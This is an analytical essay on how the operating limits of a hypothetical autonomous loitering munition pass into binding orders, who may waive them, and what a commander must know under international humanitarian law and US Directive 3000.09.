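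Amended Protocol II also contains a rule that would suit autonomous weapons better. Each party must require its armed forces to issue military instructions and operating procedures, and to train their personnel to comply with the Protocol. The December draft similarly recommended guidance, doctrine and training on what the weapon's autonomous functions can and cannot do. If a future instrument made these compulsory, the state would have to inform the captain of limits such as daytime and 40 vehicles, and the captain's duty to keep to them would come from the state's own orders.

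## How the limits become orders, and who may lift them

Armed forces can issue instructions for their own weapons without a treaty. It is harder to get a limit from the people who test a weapon to the person who launches it, in words that person has to obey. Suppose the captain serves in the US Army, whose rules are mostly public and fairly detailed. The limit of 40 civilian vehicles then passes through about nine people or documents before the launch, and it can lose its force at any of them.

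### From the test report to the unit

The limit begins as a measurement. Suppose the testers flew the munition past 1,000 civilian vehicles and it attacked ten. That gives the 1% error rate, but with only ten attacks to go on, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The one-in-three chance of a strike on a civilian vehicle, when 40 are in the area and the tanks have gone, could therefore be anything from about 18% to 52%. The test report informs the officials who decide on approval, but it binds nobody in the field. If those officials get a one-page summary instead, it may leave out the range.

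The officials then approve the munition for at most 40 vehicles. Their finding binds the army but is not addressed to the captain, so the army has to turn it into instructions. If a staff officer shortens the condition to "low civilian traffic", no captain can check it against a drone's count. Even the number is ambiguous if the traffic is moving, because a limit of 40 at the moment of launch is far looser than a limit of 40 over the whole flight. A square of 20 square kilometres is about 4.5 kilometres across, so a car at 60 kilometres an hour crosses it in four and a half minutes. If the square always contains 40 such cars, about 300 different ones pass through it during a 30-minute flight.

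The army may next write the limit into the weapon system safety rules, which apply to everyone who handles the munition or orders its use. The rules cover unintended death, which seems to include deaths from a mistaken attack on a car. But safety officers may think mainly of the crew and leave civilian traffic to the lawyers, while the lawyers may assume the safety officers have dealt with it.

The technical manual is for the crew that sets up and launches the munition. American manuals use a warning for risks of death or injury, a caution for risks of damage to equipment, and a note for useful information. A limit printed as a note loses most of its force. After a software update, a crew may also work from the old limit until the new pages arrive.

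Doctrine is written mainly for commanders, so the captain is more likely to have read it than the manual. But commanders are to follow American joint doctrine unless they judge that exceptional circumstances call for something else, and a captain who sees ten tanks about to escape will probably think the circumstances are exceptional. The Army separates techniques, which are suggested ways of doing a task, from procedures, which prescribe the steps. "Count the civilian vehicles and do not launch above 40" is a procedure, while "Consider the density of civilian traffic" is at most a technique.

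Good training could make up for weak wording. Under paragraph 2.9.b(7) of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, the services must certify that they have trained operators in a weapon's capabilities, doctrine and procedures. The training must prepare them to use the weapon with appropriate care and in line with the law, the safety rules and the expected ROE. Paragraph 2.9.b(8) requires training and doctrine that ensure commanders as well as operators understand what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when the enemy interferes.

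But only operators need the certificate, so a captain can order the weapon's use without one. Although the service must provide training for commanders, the Directive does not require a check that a particular captain has completed it.

### Rules of engagement, the mission order and the software

In American practice, the Secretary of Defense and the theatre commander issue the rules of engagement (ROE), which bind everyone in the force to which they apply. A captain could hardly overlook a limit of 40 vehicles in the ROE, but such a limit is unlikely to appear there. American ROE are permissive, so commanders may use any lawful weapon available unless a higher authority has restricted it. The rules mostly cover who counts as hostile, where troops may use force and which targets need a senior officer's approval.

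One set of ROE also covers thousands of people and dozens of weapons, each with its own envelope. If the drafters included one munition's traffic limit, they would have a hard time leaving out the others' wind limits and fuse settings, and they would have to revise the ROE after every software update. Soldiers must remember ROE under fire, often from a pocket card. An enemy who captured the card would also learn how to keep the munition on the ground by keeping 41 cars on the road.

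ROE can also restrict use without setting a number. A theatre commander might require a general's approval to launch autonomous weapons wherever civilians are on the move. Under that rule the captain would have had to ask someone with a larger staff and a legal adviser, but the answer might have come too late to strike the tanks.

The mission order is the last and most specific text before the launch. If the brigade's order forbids launches with more than 40 civilian vehicles in the search area, it binds the captain directly. But orders in a fast-moving fight are short and tend to refer to standing procedures instead of repeating them, so a limit missing from the procedures is missing from the order too. An order can also conflict with a limit. If the colonel orders the captain to stop the column with every weapon available, the captain has a specific order to attack and a general limit in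 a manual, and will probably follow the colonel.

A software lock enforces a limit without relying on anyone to obey it. In the simplest version, the operator must enter the number of civilian vehicles, and the console blocks the launch if the number is above 40. The lock is only as reliable as the count, and an operator in a hurry can enter a false number below the limit.

A more ambitious lock would have the munition count civilian vehicles itself. Suppose it counts them over the first quarter of its area and aborts if it finds 15 or more. If 40 vehicles were scattered at random across the whole area, it would abort needlessly about one time in twenty. If there were 70, it would fail to abort about one time in five. It might also attack something before it finished counting.

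Someone must also be able to lift the limits built into a weapon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which American forces depend, or prevent its use. A limit that only the manufacturer could change would conflict with that policy. The army would have to be able to change the limits itself, and decide whether a colonel at the front may also do so.

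To remedy some of these losses, the advocacy group ARI wants Congress to require a standard "model card" for military AI, which would record the assessments performed, the known failure modes and the appropriate uses. Every later document could then copy from the same source. But ARI wants the card before the government awards the contract, and realistic trials often come afterwards. The first version could hardly contain the 40, so somebody would have to keep the card up to date.

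### What Directive 3000.09 requires of the people who use the weapon

The Directive gives different duties to different people, and this affects whether the captain has to respect the limit at all.

| Paragraph | Who has the duty | What the duty is |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2.b | Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon | Use it with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, treaties, weapon system safety rules and ROE |
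| 2.12.a | Combatant commanders | Use it consistently with its design, testing, certification, operator training, doctrine, procedures and approval |
| 2.12.b | Combatant commanders | Meet the standards of 1.2.b, and follow the department's ethical principles for AI |
| 2.12.c | Combatant commanders | Ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon in a way that goes beyond the categories exempt from senior review, without specific approval |

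Paragraph 1.2.b applies to the captain, and its list does not include testing, certification or approval. The limit of 40 therefore binds the captain under that paragraph if it is in the safety rules or the ROE. If it appears only in doctrine or in the officials' approval, the captain's duty rests on "appropriate care", which leaves room for argument.

Paragraph 2.12.a does mention testing and approval, but it is addressed to combatant commanders. Because these officers use weapons only through subordinates, the captain's launch is probably also the combatant commander's use. The launch is then a failure by the command, but the paragraph is still not an order to the captain. A combatant commander can meet the duty only by giving orders down the chain, so if none reaches the captain, the main fault under 2.12.a lies higher up.

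The words "consistent with" are also open to interpretation. If the testers tested with up to 60 vehicles but the approval covers only 40, a launch over 50 vehicles is consistent with the tests but not with the approval. Since the paragraph joins its items with "and", the strictest limit should apply. A general could more plausibly defend a 32-minute flight as consistent in substance with a 30-minute limit.

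Paragraph 2.12.c matters most for weapons with more than one mode. Just Security points out that some weapons able to attack autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Switching such a weapon to its autonomous mode removes it from the exempt category, even if the hardware is unchanged. Unless that mode already has senior approval, the combatant commander must make sure the unit gets it before switching. The same applies if soldiers start hunting vehicles with a supervised gun that protects a base from drones.

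It is less clear whether 2.12.c also covers the captain's launch. The munition was never exempt, and it has its senior approval. But 2.12.c concerns how a weapon is used, and nobody has specifically approved a launch among 70 civilian vehicles. The narrower reading, which excludes the launch, seems better because 2.12.a already deals with use that departs from an approval.

The Directive's ethical principles for AI come close to the idea of an operating envelope. The reliability principle requires AI to have explicit, well-defined uses and the department to test it within those uses for as long as it is in service. This implies that other uses are untested, but does not forbid them. The Pentagon has also been slow to staff the office that oversees responsible use of AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office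 had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor.

### The revision of 2026 and faster fielding

These duties come from the January 2023 version of the Directive. The June memorandum's deadline for updating it passed on 3 September 2026, but there seems to be no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text is apparently still in force. It was the latest version in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

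The memorandum does not specify how commanders' duties should change, but two of its definitions are relevant to the envelope. It defines "reliability" as performing as required under given conditions, while "robustness" includes maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions. It is sensible to require robustness of engineers, because weapons do end up outside their envelopes, but it would be a mistake to treat that requirement as permission for commanders to use them there. Officials can widen the munition's envelope to include dusk if tests show that it works then, but not because an engineer hopes it will.

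Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with concerns about a policy revision that speeds up fielding, shortens testing or restricts the judgement of commanders and operators. He also warned of friendly fire in the letter, which DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes. American forces could lose the use of foreign bases after an accident, so an enemy might try to cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. DefenseScoop adds that the department has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the Directive's reviews.

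Congress is also considering rules. The Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, while the House committee's draft leaves more to the Pentagon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The House draft would also extend the Directive to mission planning, which an analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called a "big change". A phrase in a statute would survive the yearly revisions, but "human judgment" is too general to help a captain apply a figure of 40.

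Meanwhile the Pentagon is shortening its approval processes for some weapons. In June 2026 the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) created a single manager for unmanned systems. In October Hegseth issued a directive to speed up work on counter-drone weapons, and a spokesperson said the task force in charge "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A corrected version followed in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

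Many counter-drone weapons are exempt from senior review as supervised defensive weapons, so a shorter procurement process may matter more for them than for the captain's munition. Section 3 of the Directive still requires the services to test every autonomous weapon realistically, however they buy it. That includes weapons bought to meet urgent requests from combatant commanders. A separate directive, listed in the Department of War's policy index, *DoW Issuances*, covers those requests.

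Hegseth also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for it to start operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Under the current Directive, its commander would have all the duties in paragraph 2.12 from the first day. A single headquarters could help by turning test limits into orders for the forces under it, instead of leaving each theatre to do so.

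It could also remove a check, because the people who test a weapon now are mostly not the ones who use it. The head of US Special Operations Command is the only combatant commander the Directive also makes responsible for testing and training. If the new command bought its own weapons on that model, the general who wanted to fly the munition over 70 vehicles would also be in charge of the tests used to set the limit of 40.

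### Australia and the United Kingdom

In 2019 Australia gave the CCW's expert group a paper on its "System of Control". The paper presents control over a weapon as a series of stages, from the legal framework and design, through testing, legal review and training, to the weapon's use and an evaluation afterwards. With the 40-vehicle limit, people at a later stage may catch a problem that someone missed earlier, but everyone may also assume that someone else has caught it. The paper explains Australian practice to other governments and is not an order to Australian troops.

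The last stages of turning limits into orders may be incomplete. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, offers five draft unit procedures because official doctrine does not yet include any. An Australian captain could therefore serve under a carefully designed national system and still have no unit procedure that states the numerical limit.

The British Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its policy on dependable AI, in November 2024. Its first part is a directive, which makes it firmer than the Australian paper, and it covers all military AI, not just weapons. It puts into practice the ministry's 2022 ethical principles, under which AI must perform within acceptable parameters and the ministry must keep reviewing those parameters, particularly when forces use a system in a new context. Dusk and heavy traffic would be new contexts for the munition.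 But the policy is written more for people who run AI programmes than for those who fire weapons, so a British captain would probably have to look for the limit of 40 in the weapon's own instructions or in standing orders.

Both allies, like the Americans, describe the human role in general phrases. Britain's is "context-appropriate human involvement". Of the three countries' texts, only the American one appears to require commanders, by title, to use a weapon consistently with its testing and approval.

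### When exceeding a limit is an offence

Whether a court-martial could convict the captain merely for exceeding 40 depends more on the kind of document that contains the limit than on who set it. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the American forces, makes it an offence to violate a lawful general order or regulation, to disobey another lawful order, or to be derelict in one's duties. Prosecutors need not prove that the accused knew of a general order, which comes from the President, the Secretary or a very senior commander. For other orders, they must prove actual knowledge. For dereliction, they need only prove that the accused reasonably should have known of the duty.

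Some sentences in a regulation cannot support a charge. The Manual for Courts-Martial, which explains the Code, warns that general guidelines or advice may not be enforceable as general orders, and that an order should require or forbid a specific act. "Appropriate care" in paragraph 1.2.b is probably too vague to enforce this way, but "do not launch with more than 40 civilian vehicles in the search area" is specific enough. Directive 3000.09 also has no clause that makes violations punishable, and it assigns most of its duties to offices and senior officials.

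A prosecutor would therefore look for the limit in a brigade order, a theatre regulation, or a safety rule the Army has made compulsory. If none of these sets the limit, the remaining charge is dereliction, with the manual as evidence of what a careful captain would have done. The defence would reply that doctrine allows for exceptional circumstances.

British and Australian law make similar distinctions. The UK's Armed Forces Act 2006 makes it an offence to disobey a lawful command, and a separate offence to break standing orders that the accused knew of or could reasonably be expected to know. Australia's Defence Force Discipline Act 1982 also has separate offences for disobeying lawful commands and general orders. In either country, a national policy on AI would probably have to become a command or a standing order before a captain could commit an offence by ignoring it.

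Armies have some reason to leave limits as guidance. A captain who fears a court-martial may choose howitzers over the munition even where the howitzers would kill more civilians. But captains who treat every limit as advice may routinely claim exceptional circumstances. A better order might forbid launches above 40 unless the brigade commander agrees that every other way of stopping the tanks would do more harm. The captain would then have to explain the reasons to someone, which guidance alone does not require.

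### Who may lift a limit

Suppose the captain radios for permission to launch over 70 vehicles. Who can give it depends on where the limit came from.

| Source of the limit | Who may lift it |
|---|---|
| The law on attacks | Nobody |
| A safety rule | The authority that issued it, if the officials who accepted the risk agree |
| The senior officials' approval | The same officials, through a new approval |
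| ROE | The authority that issued them, or its superior |
| A mission order | The officer who issued it, or a superior, as long as no higher limit applies |

A brigade commander who set the limit in a mission order can change it quickly. But if the commander copied the limit from a safety rule, that rule still applies after the order changes.

For safety limits, the Directive relies on Military Standard 882E, which rates each hazard by how severe and how likely it is. Any hazard that could kill a person falls into the most severe category, and the risk is "high" unless the likelihood of death is rated remote or lower. Under Pentagon procurement rules, only the service's top acquisition official may accept a high risk. For the munition, that official would have accepted the risk at 40 vehicles. A colonel who allows 70 accepts a larger risk without the authority to do so.

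The Directive's own waiver is of little use to the captain. Under paragraph 4.2, any of four senior officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense, in cases of urgent military need, to waive Section 4 and paragraph 1.2.c, which require the senior reviews and list the points that officials must verify in them. With a waiver, the Army can field a new or substantially changed weapon before the officials have approved it. The waiver does not cover the duty of care in 1.2.b, the testing rules in Section 3, the legal review required by 2.9.c, or the duties of combatant commanders in 2.12.

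A combatant commander who received the munition under a waiver would therefore still have to use it consistently with its testing, certification and doctrine, but there would be no senior approval to follow. The limit of 40 should still reach the troops if it would have come from the test results. If only a cautious policy official would have imposed it, nobody would set it.

Neither a captain nor a combatant commander can ask for the waiver. The combatant commander may only report an urgent need through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The waiver procedure is far too slow when the tanks are less than an hour from safety. It would suit an army that expects to fight in heavy traffic for months and wants a modified munition before the reviews are finished.

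The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, as reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws, requires the Secretary to notify the congressional defence committees of any waiver within 30 days and to state the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The requirement also covers any directive that replaces 3000.09, so the current rewrite cannot end this duty. But the notice comes after the waiver, so a three-week waiver could be over before the committees heard of it. The section covers only waivers under the Directive, so a general who relaxed a limit in the ROE would not have to report it under this law.

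No waiver can change the legal limits. If the Pentagon raised the vehicle limit to 100, the captain could launch where there were 70 vehicles without disobeying it, but an attack that would do excessive harm to civilians would still be unlawful. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cites a Pentagon official who said that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, not the software. That chain includes whoever lifted the limit, but their permission does not relieve the captain of the duty to judge each attack.

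### Self-defence

Self-defence is the main ground on which a captain might exceed a limit without permission. It does not cover the original launch, because the tanks were getting away. Suppose instead that the ten tanks turn round and fire on the captain's company, with the same 70 civilian vehicles nearby.

Under the public part of the 2005 American standing ROE, unit commanders have an inherent right and obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Restrictions that a theatre commander adds for a particular mission do not limit that right. If the 40-vehicle limit were such a restriction, the captain could go ahead despite it. Oddly, a limit in the ROE would then be the first to give way under attack, though it would be among the firmest in ordinary fighting.

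A limit in a safety rule or a senior approval is different, because neither paragraph 1.2.b nor paragraph 2.12 of the Directive contains an exception for self-defence. A court-martial seems very unlikely to convict a captain who saved a company by ignoring a limit in a manual, if the launch was otherwise lawful. But the captain would have to rely on general defences and the court's good sense rather than a written permission.

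The law on attacks still applies to a unit under fire. The ICTY held in Kordić and Čerkez in 2001 that self-defence does not justify serious violations of IHL. Self-defence does affect how the rules apply, because the military advantage of stopping the tanks is greater and the captain has less time for precautions.

The munition may also defend the company poorly. With enemy tanks this close, the company's own armoured vehicles are probably inside the 20 square kilometres that it searches. Testers measured the 1% error rate on civilian vehicles, and an American armoured vehicle looks more like an enemy tank than a family car does. If the testers assumed that the munition would search only behind enemy lines, nobody knows how often it would attack the company's own soldiers.

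An army can settle such cases in advance. The Directive already does this for supervised defensive guns, which it exempts from senior review subject to conditions on who supervises the gun, what it may fire at and what it defends. An order for the captain's munition could let a company under direct attack exceed the 40-vehicle limit, but only if it was daytime, none of the company's own vehicles were in the search area and no other weapon in reach would stop the tanks with less danger to civilians.

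## What a commander must know before activating the weapon

An order that forbids launches when more than 40 civilian vehicles are on the road works only if the captain can find out how many are there. Knowledge also matters under the rules on attacks, because an attacker is judged by the harm they should have expected at launch, whatever the munition hits afterwards. How hard the captain has to look depends on the meaning of "feasible" in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I and on what judges have expected of a reasonable commander.

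### Feasible precautions and the reasonable commander

The CCW's protocols on mines and on incendiary weapons define feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible given all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. The ICRC reads Article 57 the same way, and adds that commanders must use information from all sources reasonably available to them and keep collecting and analysing it until the launch. Queguiner, in the International Review of the Red Cross, calls the rules on precautions clear standards of conduct and says their wording is flexible because people at war inevitably misjudge things.

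A destroyed car therefore does not prove a breach. Lawyers usually cite the case of General Lothar Rendulic here. In the autumn of 1944 Rendulic commanded a German army that was retreating from Finland into Norway. He expected Soviet troops to follow, so he had his men clear the population out of Finnmark, in the far north, and wreck its houses, bridges and harbours. The pursuit never reached the scale he had feared. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on this charge. *The Hostages Trial* (United Nations War Crimes Commission, 1949) records that the judges accepted that the destruction might look unnecessary in hindsight, but asked whether he had acted "within the limits of honest judgment" on the conditions as they appeared to him.

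The judges also noted that Rendulic knew so little because extreme cold and short days had made air reconnaissance almost impossible. They were much harder on generals in the same trial who could have known more. They held that a commander of occupied territory could not plead ignorance of reports sent to his own headquarters, and that he had to demand better reports if those were plainly inadequate. Those generals governed whole territories in which German troops were killing civilians by the thousand, so the ruling does not transfer directly to a captain deciding on one launch. But its reasoning, that ignorance is no defense for someone who could have cured it by asking, fits a captain who did not read the manual.

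The ICTY stated the test more objectively when it tried General Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. In the trial judgment, *Case No. IT-98-29-T*, the judges asked whether a "reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator", making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

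A captain who sincerely believes, without having checked, that the munition works at dusk might pass a test of honesty but would fail the test in Galić. States and experts have not fully settled on either test. Voss (2025), in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, notes that experts at an ICRC meeting on proportionality reached no consensus, although every suggested standard included "reasonable", "honest" or both. The Galić test is the better guide for a weapon with written limits, because the army has already given the captain the relevant information. Failing it does not by itself make the captain a criminal, because a conviction also requires proof of the captain's state of mind.

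Under either test, a commander must still look for more information. Voss, an intelligence officer in the US Air Force Reserve, quotes the ICRC's Commentary on the Protocol, under which attackers with even slight doubt about a target must call for additional information and, if necessary, order further reconnaissance.

What commanders can feasibly find out depends on their rank. A 2019 post on the ICRC's blog, written in a personal capacity, points out that a senior commander can often allocate resources that a junior one cannot, so the duty to obtain information can run up the chain of command, perhaps to the top. The post also argues that Article 57 sets no starting time, and that armies must gather information well before an attack so that commanders do not have to act blindly when a target suddenly appears.

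The captain has less than an hour, which is too short to test the munition at dusk. But the captain can still read the page of limits, send up a scout drone and radio the brigade, and lack of time is a poor excuse for skipping steps that take ten minutes. In the ICRC's view, choosing an autonomous weapon also does not excuse an attacker from precautions that would have been feasible with a different weapon.

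### What the captain has to find out

Robert Work, a former US Deputy Secretary of Defense, wrote *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, published by the think tank CNAS in 2021. He proposed that anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon should have sufficient information about its expected performance, the doctrine for its use, the intended target, the surroundings and the context, including whether civilians are present. Work offered these principles to the Pentagon as a starting point, and they are not binding.

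The list leaves out the age of the information. Voss says commanders should ask their intelligence staff when someone last located the target, whether it can move, where it might go, and how certain the analyst is and why. These questions are more pressing with an autonomous weapon, because it keeps searching after the captain has made the last decision. For the hypothetical munition, the captain needs to know roughly the following.

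| What to know | In the example | What makes it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| The envelope | The approved targets, terrain, light, duration, traffic and software version, and the error rates behind them | A software update, or a new kind of enemy camouflage |
| Conditions now | The light, the number of civilian vehicles, the number of tanks, and any ambulances or friendly vehicles nearby | Minutes, on a busy road |
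| Conditions until the weapon stops | The light half an hour from now, the evening traffic, and where the tanks could drive | A change of enemy plan, an air-raid warning or a closed bridge |
| The age of each fact | When the drone took its last picture, and which version of the manual the crew is using | Every minute of delay before launch |

Commanders can easily overlook how conditions will change after launch. If the captain launches 20 minutes before dark, the light is inside the envelope at launch, but the munition may still be searching ten minutes after dark, when the light is outside it. The captain therefore needs to know when night will fall as well as how light it is now. Traffic is harder to predict, though knowing the habits of the enemy and the town helps. The blog post suggests consulting people who understand rush hours and street layouts, and analysts who study how civilians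 normally move.

A commander's forecast becomes less reliable as the weapon searches for longer or over a wider area. After the Gulf War of 1991, the American military developed a loitering munition called LOCAAS to hunt for mobile missile launchers. It could search about 62 square miles (160 square kilometres), eight times the area the captain's munition can search. Its tests succeeded, but according to Work, the Pentagon's leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of attacking the wrong targets was too high, especially if the search grew larger or lasted longer.

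The designers of the US Navy's anti-ship Tomahawk missile, fielded in the early 1980s, tried to allow for old information about a target's position. The missile flew to where the ship was expected to be and, if it was not there, searched the area the ship could have reached at full speed in the meantime.

A captain can calculate whether a sighting is too old to rely on. Tanks driving at 30 kilometres an hour cover half a kilometre a minute, so tanks seen in the middle of the munition's search area, a square about 4.5 kilometres across, could leave it in under five minutes. A ten-minute-old sighting may be good enough if the tanks are dug in, but if they are moving, the munition may search a square that contains only civilians.

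The count of civilian vehicles may also be unreliable. An operator who counts 38 from a moving drone may have missed several under trees. Voss warns that a photograph records a single moment, and that video shows only what is inside the frame. The blog post quotes an American general who found that targeting data in Iraqi cities went out of date faster than his forces could update their imagery.

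### What a 1% error rate means on a busy road

The munition's 1% error rate means that it attacks one in a hundred of the civilian vehicles it detects. A captain could easily misread the rate as the share of its attacks that fall on civilian vehicles, but that share depends on how many civilian vehicles there are for each tank.

For a concrete case, put 20 tanks in the search area, recall that the munition attacks 95% of the tanks it detects, and assume that it is equally likely to see any vehicle first. The share of attacks that fall on civilians is then about

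(civilian vehicles × error rate) ÷ (civilian vehicles × error rate + tanks × 95%).

| Civilian vehicles | Error rate | Civilian vehicles it would attack if it saw them | Tanks it would attack if it saw them | Share of attacks on civilians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1% | 0.4 | 19 | 0.4 of 19.4, about 2% |
| 400 | 1% | 4 | 19 | 4 of 23, about 17% |
| 400 | 5% | 20 | 19 | 20 of 39, about 51% |

In the second row, the munition works as it did in the tests. Its sensors function, it runs the approved software, and it still ignores 99 of every 100 civilian vehicles. But the captain is using it on a different road with ten times as many cars, which gives it ten times as many chances to make the same rare mistake. The tests alone could not show this because they measure the error rate per vehicle, and only the user knows how many vehicles there are.

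The third row also assumes that the munition performs worse at dusk. The 5% is invented, since nobody has flown the munition at dusk, and the true figure could as well be 1% or 20%. At 5%, a launch over heavy traffic would be about as likely to destroy a civilian vehicle as a tank. If the munition also recognised fewer tanks in poor light, say 70% of them, the civilian share would rise to about 59%.

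The envelope itself also has a weakness, because it limits the number of civilian vehicles but sets no minimum number of tanks. With two tanks and 40 civilian vehicles in the area, the civilian share is 0.4 of 2.3, or about 17%, the same as with 20 tanks and 400 civilian vehicles. Yet a launch over two tanks and 40 cars meets every approved condition, so a captain who checks only the manual will miss the problem. A limit on the ratio of civilian vehicles to tanks would be more useful, though harder to apply, since tanks hide and cars usually do not.

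The 17% figure is based on the assumption that the munition is equally likely to see any vehicle first, so it is too low if the tanks are under trees and the cars are on an open road. If the munition is three times as likely to come across each car as each tank, the figure rises to about 39%. The error rate is also uncertain, and across its plausible range the 17% could be anything from about 10% to 27%.

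A court could fairly expect a captain to realise that much heavier civilian traffic means much greater danger to civilians, even if the munition works perfectly, but no court would expect the captain to calculate the expected share of attacks on civilians in the field. The army can provide that figure by printing a small grid in the manual, with the number of tanks along one side, the number of civilian vehicles along the other and the expected share in each square. Once the grid is in the manual, a commander would have to consult it to count as reasonably well informed.

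### Whether a commander can understand a learned model

Some people doubt that any commander can know enough about a weapon whose recognition software learned from examples, because nobody can fully explain its choices. The ICRC wants a treaty ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently "understand, predict and explain". US Army Colonel Ryan Bell takes a similar view in *Navigating the Minefield* (2025). He counts a system's interpretability among the elements of meaningful human control, along with situational awareness, the ability to intervene and clear accountability, and asks the Pentagon to invest in AI that can explain its outputs.

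The usual reply is that commanders need to know how the weapon performs in each set of conditions, and can leave its inner workings to engineers. Artillery officers look up the expected error in a firing table instead of solving the equations of air resistance, and the court in Martić relied on such tables to judge a rocket attack. Work's list similarly includes expected performance and capabilities, but not how the software reaches its results.

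Some supporters of a treaty ask that users understand the weapon, and a table could provide much of that understanding. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) describes users' "functional understanding" of a system as a key component of meaningful human control. Read naturally, that phrase concerns what the weapon does and when it fails, which a captain can learn without being able to read code.

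The reply is right for most of the munition's limits, as the error-rate table shows. A captain who knew every weight in the neural network but not the number of cars would be worse off than one who had a good count and knew only that the error rate was 1% by day and unknown at dusk. But a single row of the table may cover conditions that differ in important ways, which would make its error rate less reliable.

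Suppose the 1,000 civilian vehicles in the tests included 40 tractors with trailers, and the munition attacked eight of the tractors and only two of the other 960 vehicles. The report's overall rate of 1% would still be accurate. But on a road with 40 tractors full of refugees, the munition would attack about 20% of the tractors. With 20 tanks nearby, about 30% of its attacks would fall on civilians, not the 2% the captain expected. The captain had the right table and the right count, but did not know that the software responds to something tractors and tanks have in common, which is the sort of thing interpretability research is meant to find.

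The reply fails more obviously when the table has no row for the conditions, such as dusk. It also fails when the enemy chooses the conditions. An error rate measured among drivers who were not trying to affect the weapon does not hold against an enemy who parks heated metal boxes beside a hospital to draw its fire.

Test results are not a reliable guide if the weapon changes after testing. The ICRC singles out software that keeps learning after an attack starts, because it may then use force in ways the user did not foresee.

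Swarms are a harder case. When many munitions react to one another, the group may behave in ways that no single munition does, so testers can offer only probabilities for a range of expected surroundings. The ICRC finds it difficult to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects on that basis. It is less clear why relying on probabilities should be disqualifying, since firing tables consist of them and a commander who launches one munition also relies only on probabilities. A better objection to swarms is that nobody may have tested enough combinations to know the probabilities.

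In most of these cases a captain who could see inside the model would not be much safer, because less than an hour is not enough time to study how a neural network tells a tractor from a tank. Testers can do this, and if they find the problem, they can add a row for tractors to the table. The demand for interpretability therefore falls mainly on the people who test and approve the weapon. The captain's job is to know what the rows cover and to treat everything else as unknown rather than probably fine.

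An earlier CCW draft asked states to make the effects of autonomous weapons "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected to the deletion of that sentence. Predictability and reliability matter most to a captain before a launch, while traceability matters more to investigators who later need to learn why the munition hit a bus.

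### Legal advisers, training and the staff

Legal advisers can help commanders work this out. Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to ensure that legal advisers are available, when necessary, to advise military commanders "at the appropriate level" on the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol, and on how to teach them to the troops. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but it also attaches lawyers to its commands.

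The article leaves each state to decide the appropriate level. A US Army brigade normally has its own lawyer, but a captain commanding a company does not and would have to reach one by radio. With the tanks about to escape, the call may come too late, or the lawyer may have five minutes to advise and no view of the road.

Legal advice is therefore most useful before the unit moves. A brigade lawyer who has read the test results could tell the captains in advance that launches over empty desert raise few problems, that launches near a town need a call to brigade, and that nobody should launch after dark without new evidence. The lawyer needs to understand the error rates as much as the captain does. A lawyer who knows Article 57 well but takes 1% to mean one bad attack in a hundred would confidently give mistaken advice about 400 cars. Voss makes the same point about intelligence, which lawyers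 rely on as heavily as commanders do, often without knowing how analysts arrived at it.

Article 83 requires states to spread knowledge of the Conventions and the Protocol as widely as possible, in peace and in war, and to include them in military instruction. Authorities responsible for applying them in wartime must be fully acquainted with the text. These duties concern knowledge of the law rather than of the weapon, so an army could comply fully with Article 83 and still send out a captain who did not know about the 40-vehicle limit. For American forces, Directive 3000.09 fills part of this gap with its own training duties.

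Legal training and weapon training work best together because the hard cases need both. Persi Paoli and colleagues intend their scenarios partly for this purpose. Armies can use them to train legal advisers and senior decision-makers, and to test doctrine and rules of engagement before a war. A captain who has argued with a lawyer in a classroom over 70 vehicles at dusk will at least recognise the question in combat.

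The captain also depends on what other people report. The drone operator knows how old the pictures are, the technician knows that the munition received new software last night, and the intelligence officer knows that a factory on the road lets its workers out at six. American commanders publish lists of "critical information requirements", facts that their staff must report to them at once. For a unit that uses the munition, the list could include the number of civilian vehicles, the software version and the time of nightfall.

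A staff officer who picks the search area and launch time is planning an attack under Article 57, and so has their own legal duties. If they know about the shift change at the factory and don't tell the captain, they may be in breach even though the captain gave the order.

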